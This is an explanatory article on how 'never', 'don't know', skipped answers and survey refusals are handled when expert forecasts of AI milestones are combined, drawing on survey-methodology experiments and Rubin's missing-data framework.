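# How "never", "don't know" and skipped answers are handled when expert forecasts are combined

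## Forecast questions, answers without a number, and ways of combining forecasts

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) left out the "never" answers when they averaged responses to a 2012–13 survey of AI experts.

Researchers survey experts when no data can yet settle a question about the future, such as when machines will be able to do all human work, or whether an AI system will ever be conscious. They collect dates or probabilities and reduce them to a headline figure, usually the median, which is the middle value when the answers are put in order. But some experts answer "never" or "don't know", some leave the question blank, and many never open the invitation. Anyone who publishes a median has to decide how to treat these people, and that decision can change the median.

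### Two ways of asking when

In a fixed-years question, the researcher names a year and asks for the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, the researcher names a probability and asks for the year by which the event will have that probability of having happened. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used both in their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of having happened.

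Both forms of question are about the same cumulative distribution, a curve F(t) that gives one expert's probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, dropped 12 respondents whose answers broke this rule. A fixed-years question gives the expert a year and asks for the probability, while a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for the year in which the curve reaches it. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two forms logically equivalent, although respondents who get the fixed-years form tend to give later forecasts.

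F(t) need not climb to 100%. An expert who suspects that conscious machines are impossible may have a curve that flattens out at 70%, however far into the future one follows it. The missing 30% is that expert's probability at infinity, the probability that the event never happens:

P(never) = 1 − (the level at which F(t) flattens out)

An expert's median date is the first year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If the curve flattens out at 40%, no such year exists, and "never" is the right answer to the survey's 50% question. The same expert can still name a year for the 10% question. Answering "never" at a probability level p implies a probability of at least 1 − p that the event never happens. That probability may be only 10% for an expert who answers "never" at the 90% level, but it must be at least 50% for one who does so at the 50% level.

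A fixed-years question can do without a "never" box, since a sceptic can enter 0%. But an answer of 0% within 50 years doesn't show what the expert expects by 2200. On a fixed-probabilities question without such a box, a sceptic has to invent a year or skip the question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked their fixed-probabilities question without a "never" option, and they warn that this may have produced earlier and less reliable dates. They asked separately how likely it was that AI systems would never have subjective experience.

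Another design asks separately whether an event will happen and, if so, when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work). They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming it happened. The median answers were 80% and 2050.

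The second figure assumes that the event will happen eventually, but it is easy to misread as an unconditional forecast. For an expert who gave exactly those two answers, the probability of the event by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%, not 50%. It reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. The panel's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if the expert shared that forecast too, the expert's overall probability would reach 50% between those years.

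### From many curves to one figure

Suppose that n experts have each supplied a whole curve, F₁(t) to Fₙ(t). One way to combine them is to average the probabilities for each year:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This is the mean of probabilities, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) gives the general formula, in which each expert has a weight and the weights add up to one. The AI surveys weight everybody equally. Grace and colleagues combined their 2016 forecasts this way and took the date at which the combined curve reached 50%.

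The linear pool makes "never" easy to handle when the experts have stated a probability for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that outcome. "Never", represented as infinity, is one of the possible outcomes, so its pooled probability is the average of the probabilities the experts gave it.

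The other common method is to find each expert's 50% date, put the dates in order and take the middle one. That is the median across experts, or the median expert's date. It is a different quantity from the median of the combined distribution, and the two can lie years apart. Here are three invented experts:

| Probability that the event has happened by | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
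| Expert A | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Expert B | 20% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Expert C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean of the three | 23% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Median of the three | 20% | 50% | 65% | 75% |

A reaches 50% in 2040, B in 2050 and C some time after 2070, if at all. The median expert's date is 2050, but the combined curve does not reach 50% until 2060 because of expert C. The median across experts depends only on C's date being later than B's, so it is the same whether C has 2080 in mind or never. The combined curve is the mean of the experts' probabilities, so it also depends on how strongly C doubts the event. If C had put the chance by 2060 at 35% instead of 5%, the combined curve would have stood at 60% that year, while the median expert's date would still have been 2050.

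Summaries can report either figure as "experts give a 50% chance by" a certain year, but the first describes the person in the middle of the group, while the second describes a forecast that perhaps nobody in the group holds.

The last row of the table is the median of the three probabilities in each year, and it also reaches 50% in 2050. Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that, in general, taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability. When the number of experts is odd, this is because the median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the experts give at least 50% for 2050. Those are the same experts whose 50% dates fall in 2050 or earlier.

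The invented table also shows a pattern that Adamczewski found in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median curve runs below the mean curve in the early years, because a few experts with short timelines raise the mean, and above it later, because a few sceptics lower the mean. The gap between the two curves' 50% dates depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues used a rule of their own, which fits a two-parameter curve to each expert's answers and takes the median of each parameter, and got nearly the same 50% year as with the mean of probabilities.

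Another method is to average the experts' dates instead of their probabilities. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes this as averaging the experts' curves horizontally, whereas the linear pool averages them vertically. Horizontal averaging is a serious option for ordinary quantities such as economic growth or inflation. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two combined forecasts have the same mean and that the horizontal one is always less spread out. Averaging dates fails when some experts answer "never", because the average of 2040 and infinity is infinity, and a few extremely distant years distort the result nearly as much. The choice in AI surveys is therefore mostly between the mean of probabilities and some kind of median.

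### Four kinds of answer without a number

A "never" answer is a reply that the event will not happen or, if the researcher named a probability level, that the event's probability will never reach that level. A "don't know" answer is an explicit reply that the respondent has no estimate, including "not sure" and "no opinion".

A skipped question is one that a respondent saw but left blank while answering others. Survey methodologists call this item nonresponse. Before counting blanks, an analyst has to check that respondents were shown the question, because people who never saw it didn't decide to skip it. Long surveys often show each question to only a random part of the sample, as Grace and colleagues did in 2023. Zhang and colleagues had to send out a corrected version after a technical error removed some questions from part of their survey.

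A survey refusal, also called unit nonresponse, is an invited expert who does not take part at all. The word "refusal" is slightly misleading because it also covers people who never saw the invitation, for example because a spam filter caught it. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's guide to classifying such cases, *Standard Definitions* (2023), has separate formulas for refusal rates and contact rates, but researchers can seldom tell the two groups apart in surveys sent by email.

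The number of people who decline a survey can differ greatly from the number who skip its questions. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers contacted took part, but over 90% of those who saw any given question answered it, so nearly all of the missing forecasts are those of people who did not take part. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lost people at both stages. They invited 2,652 researchers and received 524 responses, but excluded 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions. After a few more exclusions, 296 remained, about 11% of those invited.

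Only the first of the four kinds is inherently a forecast. An expert who answers "never" to the 50% question is claiming that the curve F(t) stays below one half for all time. This is less precise than a year, but it is still a claim about the event, and the event can prove it wrong. A "don't know" makes no such claim. The expert may have thought hard and found every date about equally plausible, may have no view at all, or may not have understood the definition, and the reply is the same in each case. A blank can come from boredom or lack of time as easily as from doubt.

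Refusals are the hardest to interpret, because some of them express a view. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which he called biased, and told them that "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". He probably would not have given an early date, but he gave none, and most people who ignore a survey don't explain why. Refusals can cause what AAPOR calls nonresponse error, which arises when the people who did not respond differ from those who did in ways that matter to the survey's subject. The response rate alone does not show whether this error exists.

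### Three treatments, and a panel of eleven

An analyst can leave these answers out and compute the result from the remaining experts' forecasts, or replace them with estimated forecasts, a method statisticians call imputation. An analyst can also count "never" as an infinitely distant date, which sorts after every calendar year. A study can treat the four kinds of answer differently, for instance by counting "never" as infinity and leaving out the "don't know" answers.

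A small invented panel is enough to show that the choice has consequences. Eleven experts are asked for the year by which some event is 50% likely, and they answer:

2030, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2050, 2070, 2100, never, never, don't know, don't know.

Each expert gave at most one point on a curve, so the mean of probabilities can't be calculated without further assumptions. The median depends on which answers are counted. It is 2045 for the seven experts who gave a year, and 2050 if the two who said "never" are included and placed after 2100. If the remaining two experts are also included, the median is the sixth of eleven answers, but which answer is sixth depends on where those two belong in the order, and they said only "don't know".

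## What "don't know" and "never" express, and how the answer options change their number

The two "don't know" answers in the panel of eleven look identical, but one may come from an expert with no view and the other from an expert who had a fairly definite forecast and did not care to type it in. "Never" is ambiguous too. Many more people also say "don't know" when the questionnaire offers it as an option.

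### What a "don't know" can mean

Some respondents have no belief to report. For example, a computer-vision specialist who has never thought about machine consciousness has no date in mind, so no later calculation can recover one.

Others have a belief that is too vague to state as one number. An expert may have followed the subject for years and put the chance of conscious AI by 2050 somewhere between 10% and 60%. Economists call this an imprecise probability. It rules out a good deal, including near-certainty, but the expert cannot enter it on a form that accepts only a single number.

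Other respondents could work out a number but don't want to make the effort. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving whatever answer is good enough to get to the next question. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of a classic work on question wording adds respondents who have an opinion but would rather not reveal it. That could easily apply to an employee of an AI company.

A respondent may also say "don't know" because they reject the question. Dreyfus rejected a whole questionnaire, but a milder critic might answer most of it and say "don't know" only where the wording seems confused, for instance on a question that presents "subjective experience" as something that arrives in a particular year.

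Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, use a model from psychology that divides answering into five steps. The respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, infer an answer, fit that answer to the response format, and decide whether to disclose it. A "don't know" can arise at any step, and the remedy depends on which one. A clearer definition helps someone who did not understand the question, and a box that accepts ranges helps someone whose answer did not fit the format, but neither helps with a respondent who just wants to finish the survey.

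### What a "never" can mean

In its plainest sense, "never" means that the forecaster thinks the event is impossible. For example, someone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious expects that no computer will ever be conscious, under any circumstances.

But an expert can think an event perfectly possible and still expect that something will prevent it. Suppose that, in every year before the matter is settled, an expert sees a 1% chance that researchers build some machine and a 0.5% chance that a war or a permanent ban ends the attempt. The probability that the machine ever arrives is then

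1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67%

This expert's curve F(t) reaches 50% after 92 years and never reaches 90%, so "never" is the correct answer at the 90% level even though the expert has no doubt that the machine could exist. Without the 0.5% risk, the curve would reach 50% after 69 years and 90% after 230.

Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by telling respondents what to assume. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Grace and colleagues used the same assumption and also told people to think about feasibility, not adoption, so that a machine nobody chose to use would still count. A respondent who expects governments to ban AI research still has to guess whether a ban is a "disruption".

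Other people write "never" about an event they would place five centuries away, because "2500" looks absurdly precise. A panel's median is usually the same whichever kind of "never" someone meant. But the meaning does affect the date if ever, which is the median year assuming the event happens at some point, because that calculation should include an expert who privately thinks 2500 and exclude one who thinks the event is impossible.

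### Offering "don't know" as an option

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the best-known experiments on this and collected them in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. One comes from the 1974 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample whether the local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. The other half heard the same question with "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" added. Survey researchers call such an addition a filter. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) gives the figures for 1974 and for a repeat in 1982. Between 720 and 755 people heard each version each time. The last row below is recalculated without the "don't know" answers.

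| | 1974, no filter | 1974, filter | 1982, no filter | 1982, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Not harshly enough, among those with an opinion | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The filter raised the share of "don't know" answers by 22 percentage points in 1974 and by about 11 in 1982. But it hardly changed the balance of opinion among the remaining respondents in either year, and Schuman and Scott found no significant difference between the two versions for this group.

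For this question, at least, this supports leaving such answers out. But comparing surveys that offer different options can be misleading. A pollster who had used the plain question in 1974 and the filtered one in 1982 would have seen the share of all respondents who wanted harsher courts go from 77.9% to 76.3%, and would have reported no real change. When either version was used in both years, the share rose by at least eight points.

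Because people were randomly assigned to hear the filter or not, one can estimate how the extra 22% would have answered without it. With the filter, "not harshly enough" lost 17.6 points and the other answer lost 4.6, so this group would have split about 79 to 21. That is close to the split among everyone else and far from the 50–50 split expected from random guessing.

One reading is that the filter removes made-up opinions. In other experiments, Schuman and Presser asked about obscure legislation and, according to Effortmark, concluded that around 30% of the public will give an opinion on a proposed law they know nothing about if they aren't offered a "don't know". These people made what Schuman and Presser call "an educated (though often wrong) guess" about the law, then gave a sensible opinion on the law they had imagined, rather than answering at random. A 79 to 21 split would be expected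 if people with no knowledge of their local courts fell back on a general feeling that judges are soft. Similarly, an AI researcher who meets an unfamiliar definition of "high-level machine intelligence" can guess at its meaning and give a date that is reasonable for that guess but not for the machine the survey defined.

A rival explanation is that offering "don't know" invites people to avoid the effort of answering. Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued this in "The Impact of 'No Opinion' Response Options on Data Quality" (2002), using nine experiments from three household surveys conducted face-to-face and by telephone around 1990. If the option removed only people with nothing to say, the remaining answers should have been of better quality. But leaving it out did not make people's answers less consistent over time or less sensible in response to a change in the question. The option was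 most popular among less educated respondents and towards the end of a survey, when people are tired. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it loses real opinions without improving the data.

For two decades most survey methodologists accepted that conclusion. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested it again in a preregistered online experiment in the United States. They found that the option does change measured policy preferences, but mainly among poorly informed people and on issues that get little public attention. This fits the courts experiment fairly well, since courts and crime are familiar topics and the balance of opinion did not change.

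Both readings can be true at once, and the wording of the option probably decides which effect is larger. Schuman and Presser's filter asked whether people had enough *information*, so someone who had a definite leaning but thought they knew little could honestly say they didn't. Asking experts the same thing about the year in which machines will do all human work would almost be inviting them to decline, because nobody has enough information to say. Fewer people with a leaning would choose an option worded "I have no estimate".

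Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, suggests as a rule of thumb that pollsters should offer "don't know" unless nearly everyone in the sample can be expected to hold a view already. Nearly all AI researchers can be expected to hold a view on progress on coding benchmarks, but this is probably not true of the date of the first conscious machine. On that topic, they may be closer to the poorly informed public in the experiments than to experts.

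If a survey has no "don't know" option, researchers can't rely on skipped questions to identify people without a view. Pew Research Center reports that people are much less likely to skip questions online than when they speak to an interviewer, and AI researchers mostly fill in surveys online. So if over 90% of them answer a question, as in the 2023 survey, this is weak evidence that over 90% had a forecast before they saw the question.

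### "Don't know" written as 50%

A person who has no idea but must enter a probability may well choose 50%, because "fifty-fifty" often means "who can say?" in ordinary speech. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noticed that surveys on fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, produced an excess of answers at exactly 50. In two studies they traced the excess to the open-ended format, in which people supply any number they like. It disappeared when respondents saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

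This matters most when the true opinions are low. Suppose a share s of respondents write 50% to mean "no idea", and the rest give probabilities that average m. The published mean is

(1 − s) × m + s × 50%

If respondents who have an opinion give an average probability of 5%, and one respondent in ten has no opinion and writes 50%, the overall mean rises to 9.5%, almost double. The median would usually move much less. For an event that most people put near 50%, neither the mean nor the median would change noticeably.

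Not every 50% is a disguised "don't know", though. Someone whose honest estimate is 46% may round it. Kleinjans and van Soest built a statistical model to separate the two, using answers that members of the US Health and Retirement Study gave between 1994 and 2006. This study interviews Americans aged 50 and over every two years, and the model used 14,584 of them. In the model, a person first does one of three things: gives a genuine estimate, says "don't know" or refuses, or writes 50 as an expression of complete uncertainty. A person with a genuine estimate then rounds it to a multiple of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. The probability of seeing a 50 is therefore

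P(50) = P(genuine) × Σ P(rounds to multiples of r) × P(estimate lies within r/2 of 50) + P(no idea, writes 50)

where the sum runs over the five values of r. For someone who rounds to multiples of 50, any estimate between 25 and 75 comes out as 50.

The model can separate rounding from ignorance because heavy rounding also increases the number of answers at 0 and 100. People who round to multiples of 50 turn estimates below 25 into 0 and estimates above 75 into 100, which produces peaks at both ends of the scale. Rounding alone therefore cannot explain a tall peak at 50 with very few answers at 0 and 100.

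The share of 50% answers that meant "no idea" varied widely between questions. Asked about the chance that poor health would limit their work within ten years, 32% of respondents answered 50%. Kleinjans and van Soest estimated from their model that 22% of respondents gave that answer because they had no idea, which is about seven in ten of the 50s. The share was about three in ten for the chance of working full-time past age 62, and under one in a hundred for the chance of leaving a bequest of $10,000 or more. Respondents with a lasting tendency to say "don't know" also tended to write an uninformative 50, which supports the idea that some people substitute one for the other, perhaps because writing 50 feels more polite than admitting ignorance.

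The model infers all this from the shape of the distribution, and respondents weren't asked what they meant. Kleinjans and van Soest extended the model to six questions in the version published in 2014, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*. Uninformative 50s again mattered for some of the questions, but the estimated distribution of people's real probabilities changed little when the model accounted for rounding, 50s and missing answers.

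Surveys can ask people directly what they meant by their number. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then say whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. This follow-up question takes a few seconds and lets the analyst set aside only the 50s that mean "don't know". Once the survey is over, the analyst can only adjust the totals. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) worked on ways to redistribute the surplus 50s across the scale.

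All of this applies to fixed-years questions. A fixed-probabilities question asks for a number of years, so a person with no idea can't write 50%. They seem most likely to write a round number of years instead, such as 50 or 100, but the experiments on fifty-fifty answers did not test this.

### Letting people give a range

The economists Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari went further and let people say how vague their probabilities were. In 2016 they added questions to the Health and Retirement Study, and analysed the replies of 1,255 people aged 50 or over who had never been diagnosed with dementia. The interviewer asked each person for the percent chance that they would develop it. If the person gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or rounded. Anyone who had rounded could then give a more exact number or a range, such as "less than 20 percent".

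When people insisted that they did not know, the interviewer instead asked whether they felt uncertain about the chances or meant something else, and invited those who felt uncertain to give a range. These two short questions separate an imprecise probability from the other meanings of "don't know".

| First reply | People | Exact number | Rounded number | Range or imprecise | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
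| 0% | 206 | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 233 | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| Any other reply, including ranges and "don't know" | 816 | 27.1% | 13.2% | 53.9% | 5.8% |
| Everyone | 1,255 | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% | 4.4% |

Nearly half of the sample had no single probability in mind, although only 6.5% volunteered a range at the start. The rest of this group gave a number because the interviewer asked for one. Half of the ranges were at most 20 points wide, but a tenth were at least 80 points wide, which is barely different from "don't know".

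The row for 50% fits poorly with the fifty-fifty theory. If 50 were a code for "no idea", the people who gave it should have had unusually wide ranges. But they were only slightly more likely to end with a range than others who began with a number, and both groups had a median range of 20 points. More than a quarter said they meant exactly 50. The most likely explanation is that the meaning of 50% depends on the question, as Kleinjans and van Soest also found, so an analyst who deletes every 50 will discard many genuine forecasts.

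An answer of 0% is the closest thing in this study to a "never". Almost three-quarters of the people who gave it confirmed that it was exact. But about one in six had an imprecise probability, and among those who then gave a range, the median width was again 20 points. By 0% they had meant something like "low, but I can't say how low". If experts behave the same way, most who answer zero on a fixed-years question mean exactly that, and a minority mean a small but real probability. Extending this to a "never" about AI is a guess, since people judge their own chance of dementia on quite different grounds.

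Ranges carry information that a single number hides, but they complicate the combined forecast. If three experts answer 20%, "10% to 40%" and "30% to 70%", the mean of their probabilities is also a range, from 20% (the average of 20, 10 and 30) to 43% (the average of 20, 40 and 70). A newspaper will ask for one figure, and if the analyst uses the midpoints to produce it, much of the extra information in the ranges is lost.

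About 30% of the people who gave both a number and a range chose a range that excluded their own number, so a range is not just an error bar around the first answer. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari treat the later answer as the truer one, but acknowledge that the follow-up questions may have led some people to think harder and change their minds. That may be a benefit in a forecasting survey, but it means that results obtained with follow-up questions are not strictly comparable with earlier results obtained without them.

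### Asking "whether" before "when"

A date question with no other options makes one box do the work of several. The researcher can divide it by asking first for the probability that the event ever happens, and then for the date on the assumption that it does. If p is the first answer and G(t) is the expert's probability that the event has happened by time t, given that it happens at all, the overall curve is

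F(t) = p × G(t)

and it flattens out at p. The expert's 50% date is the year in which G(t) reaches 50% / p, which for p = 60% is the 83% point of the conditional forecast. So a researcher who collects only the median of G(t) can't work out the overall 50% date of anyone who has doubts, and needs at least one or two later points on the curve as well. That is the main cost of the design: three or four numbers for each event in place of one.

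A survey that asks "Will this ever happen?" as a yes-or-no question, and asks for a date only from those who say yes, avoids asking for a probability but loses the date forecasts of those who say no. An expert who sees a 40% chance will say no, and the researcher never learns the year by which that expert thinks the chance reaches 10%. Asking for p, the probability that the event ever happens, avoids this.

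Combining the answers needs some care too. Suppose expert A is 90% sure that the event will happen and expert B gives it 10%, and both name a date if ever. A simple median or average of such dates treats the two alike. The mean of probabilities does not, because the combined forecast, given that the event happens, is

G(t) = [p₁G₁(t) + … + pₙGₙ(t)] / [p₁ + … + pₙ]

and A's date counts nine times as much as B's. Both calculations have a use. The first describes what the experts would expect if they all turned out to be wrong about impossibility, and the second follows from averaging their overall curves. A published "date if ever" ought to come with a statement of which one it is.

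There is some evidence that dividing a question this way makes it easier to answer. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari also asked people about their chances of buying long-term-care insurance or entering a nursing home, first unconditionally and then assuming they knew whether they would develop dementia. The share with imprecise probabilities was substantially lower for the conditional questions, which removed one source of uncertainty. The imprecision remains in the probability of the condition, which for conscious AI is the part that experts find hardest.

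A conditional question is also odd for people who think the event is impossible, because they have to imagine that they are wrong and then estimate when it would happen. Some will skip the question, but an analyst can easily handle those blanks if p is 0%, since G(t) then has no effect on F(t).

A "whether" question with a deadline also doesn't distinguish "later" from "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's question stopped at 2100, so an expert who was sure that artificial general intelligence would come in 2150 and one who was sure that it never would could both have answered 0%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask whether it will ever happen or add a "later than 2100" option. A further question about the reason is needed to separate experts who think it is impossible from those who think it will be prevented. Few busy experts will answer these extra questions for more than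 one or two events.

Adding separate boxes for "never" and "don't know" takes much less work. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a blank or invented year came from a sceptic or from someone with no view, unless the survey also asks about "never" separately, as Dreksler and colleagues did. Even with both boxes, researchers can't tell why someone ticked one, and in the AIMS survey of the US public the shares choosing "never" and "not sure" differ with the question. The "don't know" box also brings back the risk, described by Krosnick and colleagues, that people will tick it to save time. Researchers can limit that risk by following the box with a request for a range, as in the dementia study, so that ticking it no longer saves work.

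### Would experts react in the same way?

Almost all of these results come from the general public, and some won't apply to experts. Low education was one of the best predictors of choosing "no opinion" in the household surveys, and experts are highly educated. Kleinjans and van Soest also found that people with more education and better memory scores left fewer answers missing. In the dementia study, however, more educated respondents were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, even though they rounded less. If these patterns hold for people with doctorates, experts will rarely leave a probability blank but will often have a range in mind when they enter a single number.

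No one seems to have given a "don't know" option to a random half of a group of AI experts and compared the two halves' forecasts. The closest evidence comes from the surveys by Grace and colleagues, who randomly assigned experts either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions. The experts' forecasts varied with the form of the question, but this doesn't show how many of them would choose "don't know" if they could.

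Such an experiment would not need a large survey. Zhang and colleagues had 296 usable respondents. With that many people split into two groups of 148, even the smaller effect from the courts experiment, a rise in "don't know" from 3.8% to 14.4%, would be about three times its standard error, so the experiment could detect it. Finding out whether the option also moves the median date would take many more people, because experts' dates are spread over a century or more.

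## Leaving the answers out

The simplest and most common treatment is to delete every answer without a number and take the median of the rest. In the panel of eleven, this leaves seven dates with a median of 2045. An accurate label for that figure would be "the median among the seven of eleven experts who gave a year". Shortening the label to "experts expect it by 2045" would be misleading, because four of the eleven gave no year.

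### Whom the figure describes

When answers are left out, medians from the same survey can be based on different groups of respondents. Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses to a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI existing. For each, they could choose a year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two ticked "never" at 10%, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%. The published medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 leave these answers out, so the 50% median is based on at most 163 responses and the 90% median on at most 142.

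In a small panel, leaving out "never" answers can produce an impossible result. Suppose three experts give 50% dates of 2040, 2060 and 2070. The expert who said 2040 gives 2050 as the 90% date, and the other two answer "never" at that level. The median 50% date is 2060, but the median 90% date without the "never" answers is 2050, so the panel appears to become 90% sure ten years before it becomes 50% sure.

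Studies that follow forecasters over time often drop some forecasters entirely instead of leaving out single answers. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) uses a survey of inflation forecasts with more than 130 participants over its history, many of them absent for long stretches. Its main analysis keeps the 16 who submitted most often. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) keeps the hundred most active members of a forecasting study, and even then about 42% of the entries in one of its tables of forecasts are missing. Dropping less active forecasters is reasonable when the aim is to compare ways of combining forecasts, but the results then describe unusually persistent forecasters.

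### Rubin's three cases

The harm from deletion depends on why the answers are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin complained in a draft, *Missing at Random* (1973), that most articles on missing values ignored the process that caused them. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he worked out when an analyst can safely ignore that process. Statisticians now distinguish three cases and usually credit them all to the 1976 paper, although Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in it.

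Let Y be the date an expert has in mind and X everything the analyst knows about that expert, such as field and seniority.

Answers are **missing completely at random** if everyone is equally likely to have a missing answer:

P(missing | X, Y) = P(missing)

In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed some questions to only a random part of their sample. The people who did not see a question would, on average, have given the same forecasts as those who did, so leaving them out makes the median less precise but does not bias it.

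Answers are **missing at random** if the chance of a missing answer differs between groups that the analyst can identify, but doesn't depend on the date within each group:

P(missing | X, Y) = P(missing | X)

The term "missing at random" is misleading because it sounds like pure chance, but it also covers cases where some known groups respond less than others. Müller and Bostrom's four groups of experts may be an example. Of the 111 people they invited from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% responded, with a median 50% date of 2040. Only 10% of the roughly 250 members of a Greek AI association responded, with a median of 2050. The conference group therefore received 20% of the invitations but gave 42% of the responses. The overall median was 2040.

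If the non-respondents in each group held the same views as the respondents, the analyst can correct for the missing answers by weighting each group by its share of the invitations. The corrected median would have to lie between 2040 and 2050, probably nearer to 2050, which was the median in two groups that together received 64% of the invitations. Pooling the answers without weights makes no such correction, which is why *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* warns that most simple fixes work only when answers are missing completely at random.

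In the third case, which statisticians call **missing not at random**, the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even among experts who look identical in the data. For example, an expert who privately thinks 2300 may leave the box blank to avoid looking foolish, while a similar colleague who thinks 2045 fills it in. Weighting the responses by field or seniority cannot correct for this.

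Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to respond. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. Two expected HLMI earlier than the median of their group, and one later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, but three replies can hardly settle it, and the 25 who still didn't reply may be the people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea.

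In general, analysts can't tell whether answers are missing at random without the missing dates, so they have to make that assumption or collect more information.

Statisticians also use "missing at random" in a weaker and a stronger sense. Rubin's original condition applies only to the pattern of gaps that occurred, but most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. If sceptics are more likely to skip a question but everyone happens to answer it, the data meet the original condition and fail the stricter one. Mealli and Rubin (2015) named the stricter condition "missing always at random" in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*. An analyst needs the stricter condition to judge whether a survey method tends to give a biased median, because bias depends on what would happen if the survey were repeated.

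### Why dropping "never" can only bring the median forward

A person who ticks "never" has not left a gap. The analyst makes the gap, and makes it because of what the person answered:

P(removed | a year) = 0 and P(removed | "never") = 1

This holds whatever else the analyst knows about the respondents, so a deleted "never" always belongs to Rubin's third case. Unlike a blank, though, a "never" has a known place after every date when the answers are sorted from earliest to latest. Deleting the "never" answers therefore either moves the median earlier or leaves it unchanged.

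In the panel of eleven, dropping the two "never" answers moved the median from 2050 to 2045. It would have stayed at 2050 if the expert who said 2045 had said 2050 instead. In real surveys, experts often give the same date because people like round years. How far the median moves depends on how many people said "never" and how far apart the dates near the middle are.

Leaving out the "never" answers can likewise only raise the share of experts who expect an event by a given year. Müller and Bostrom published the results of a live poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, which asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 23 chose a time within 50 years, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The median answer is "more than 50 years" with or without the "never" votes. But leaving those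 votes out raises the share who thought it could happen within 50 years from 19% to 32%.

Leaving out "never" answers can even reverse the apparent trend between surveys. Suppose the two experts who said "never" answer 2150 and 2200 in a repeat survey, while everyone else answers as before. The median of the nine dates is now 2050, five years later than the median first published, although the only experts who changed their minds now think the event more likely. An analyst who kept the "never" answers would have reported 2050 both times.

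Deleting a "don't know" could shift the combined forecast in either direction, because nobody knows what the person would have answered. Some blanks probably come from sceptics. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" on a question about routes to HLMI. Taken literally, that implies "never" at every probability level, but only 1.2% ticked "never" at the 10% level. Most of the others must have given a year anyway or left the box empty. Some may have ticked the option carelessly, but treating every blank in such a survey as missing at random is still risky.

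### The median of dated answers and the date if ever

Removing the "never" answers gives the median date among the experts who named one. This differs from the date experts expect "if it happens at all". Calculating that date means keeping everyone who gives the event any chance and rescaling each person's forecast, so that the rescaled forecast reaches 50% when F(t) is halfway to the level at which it flattens out.

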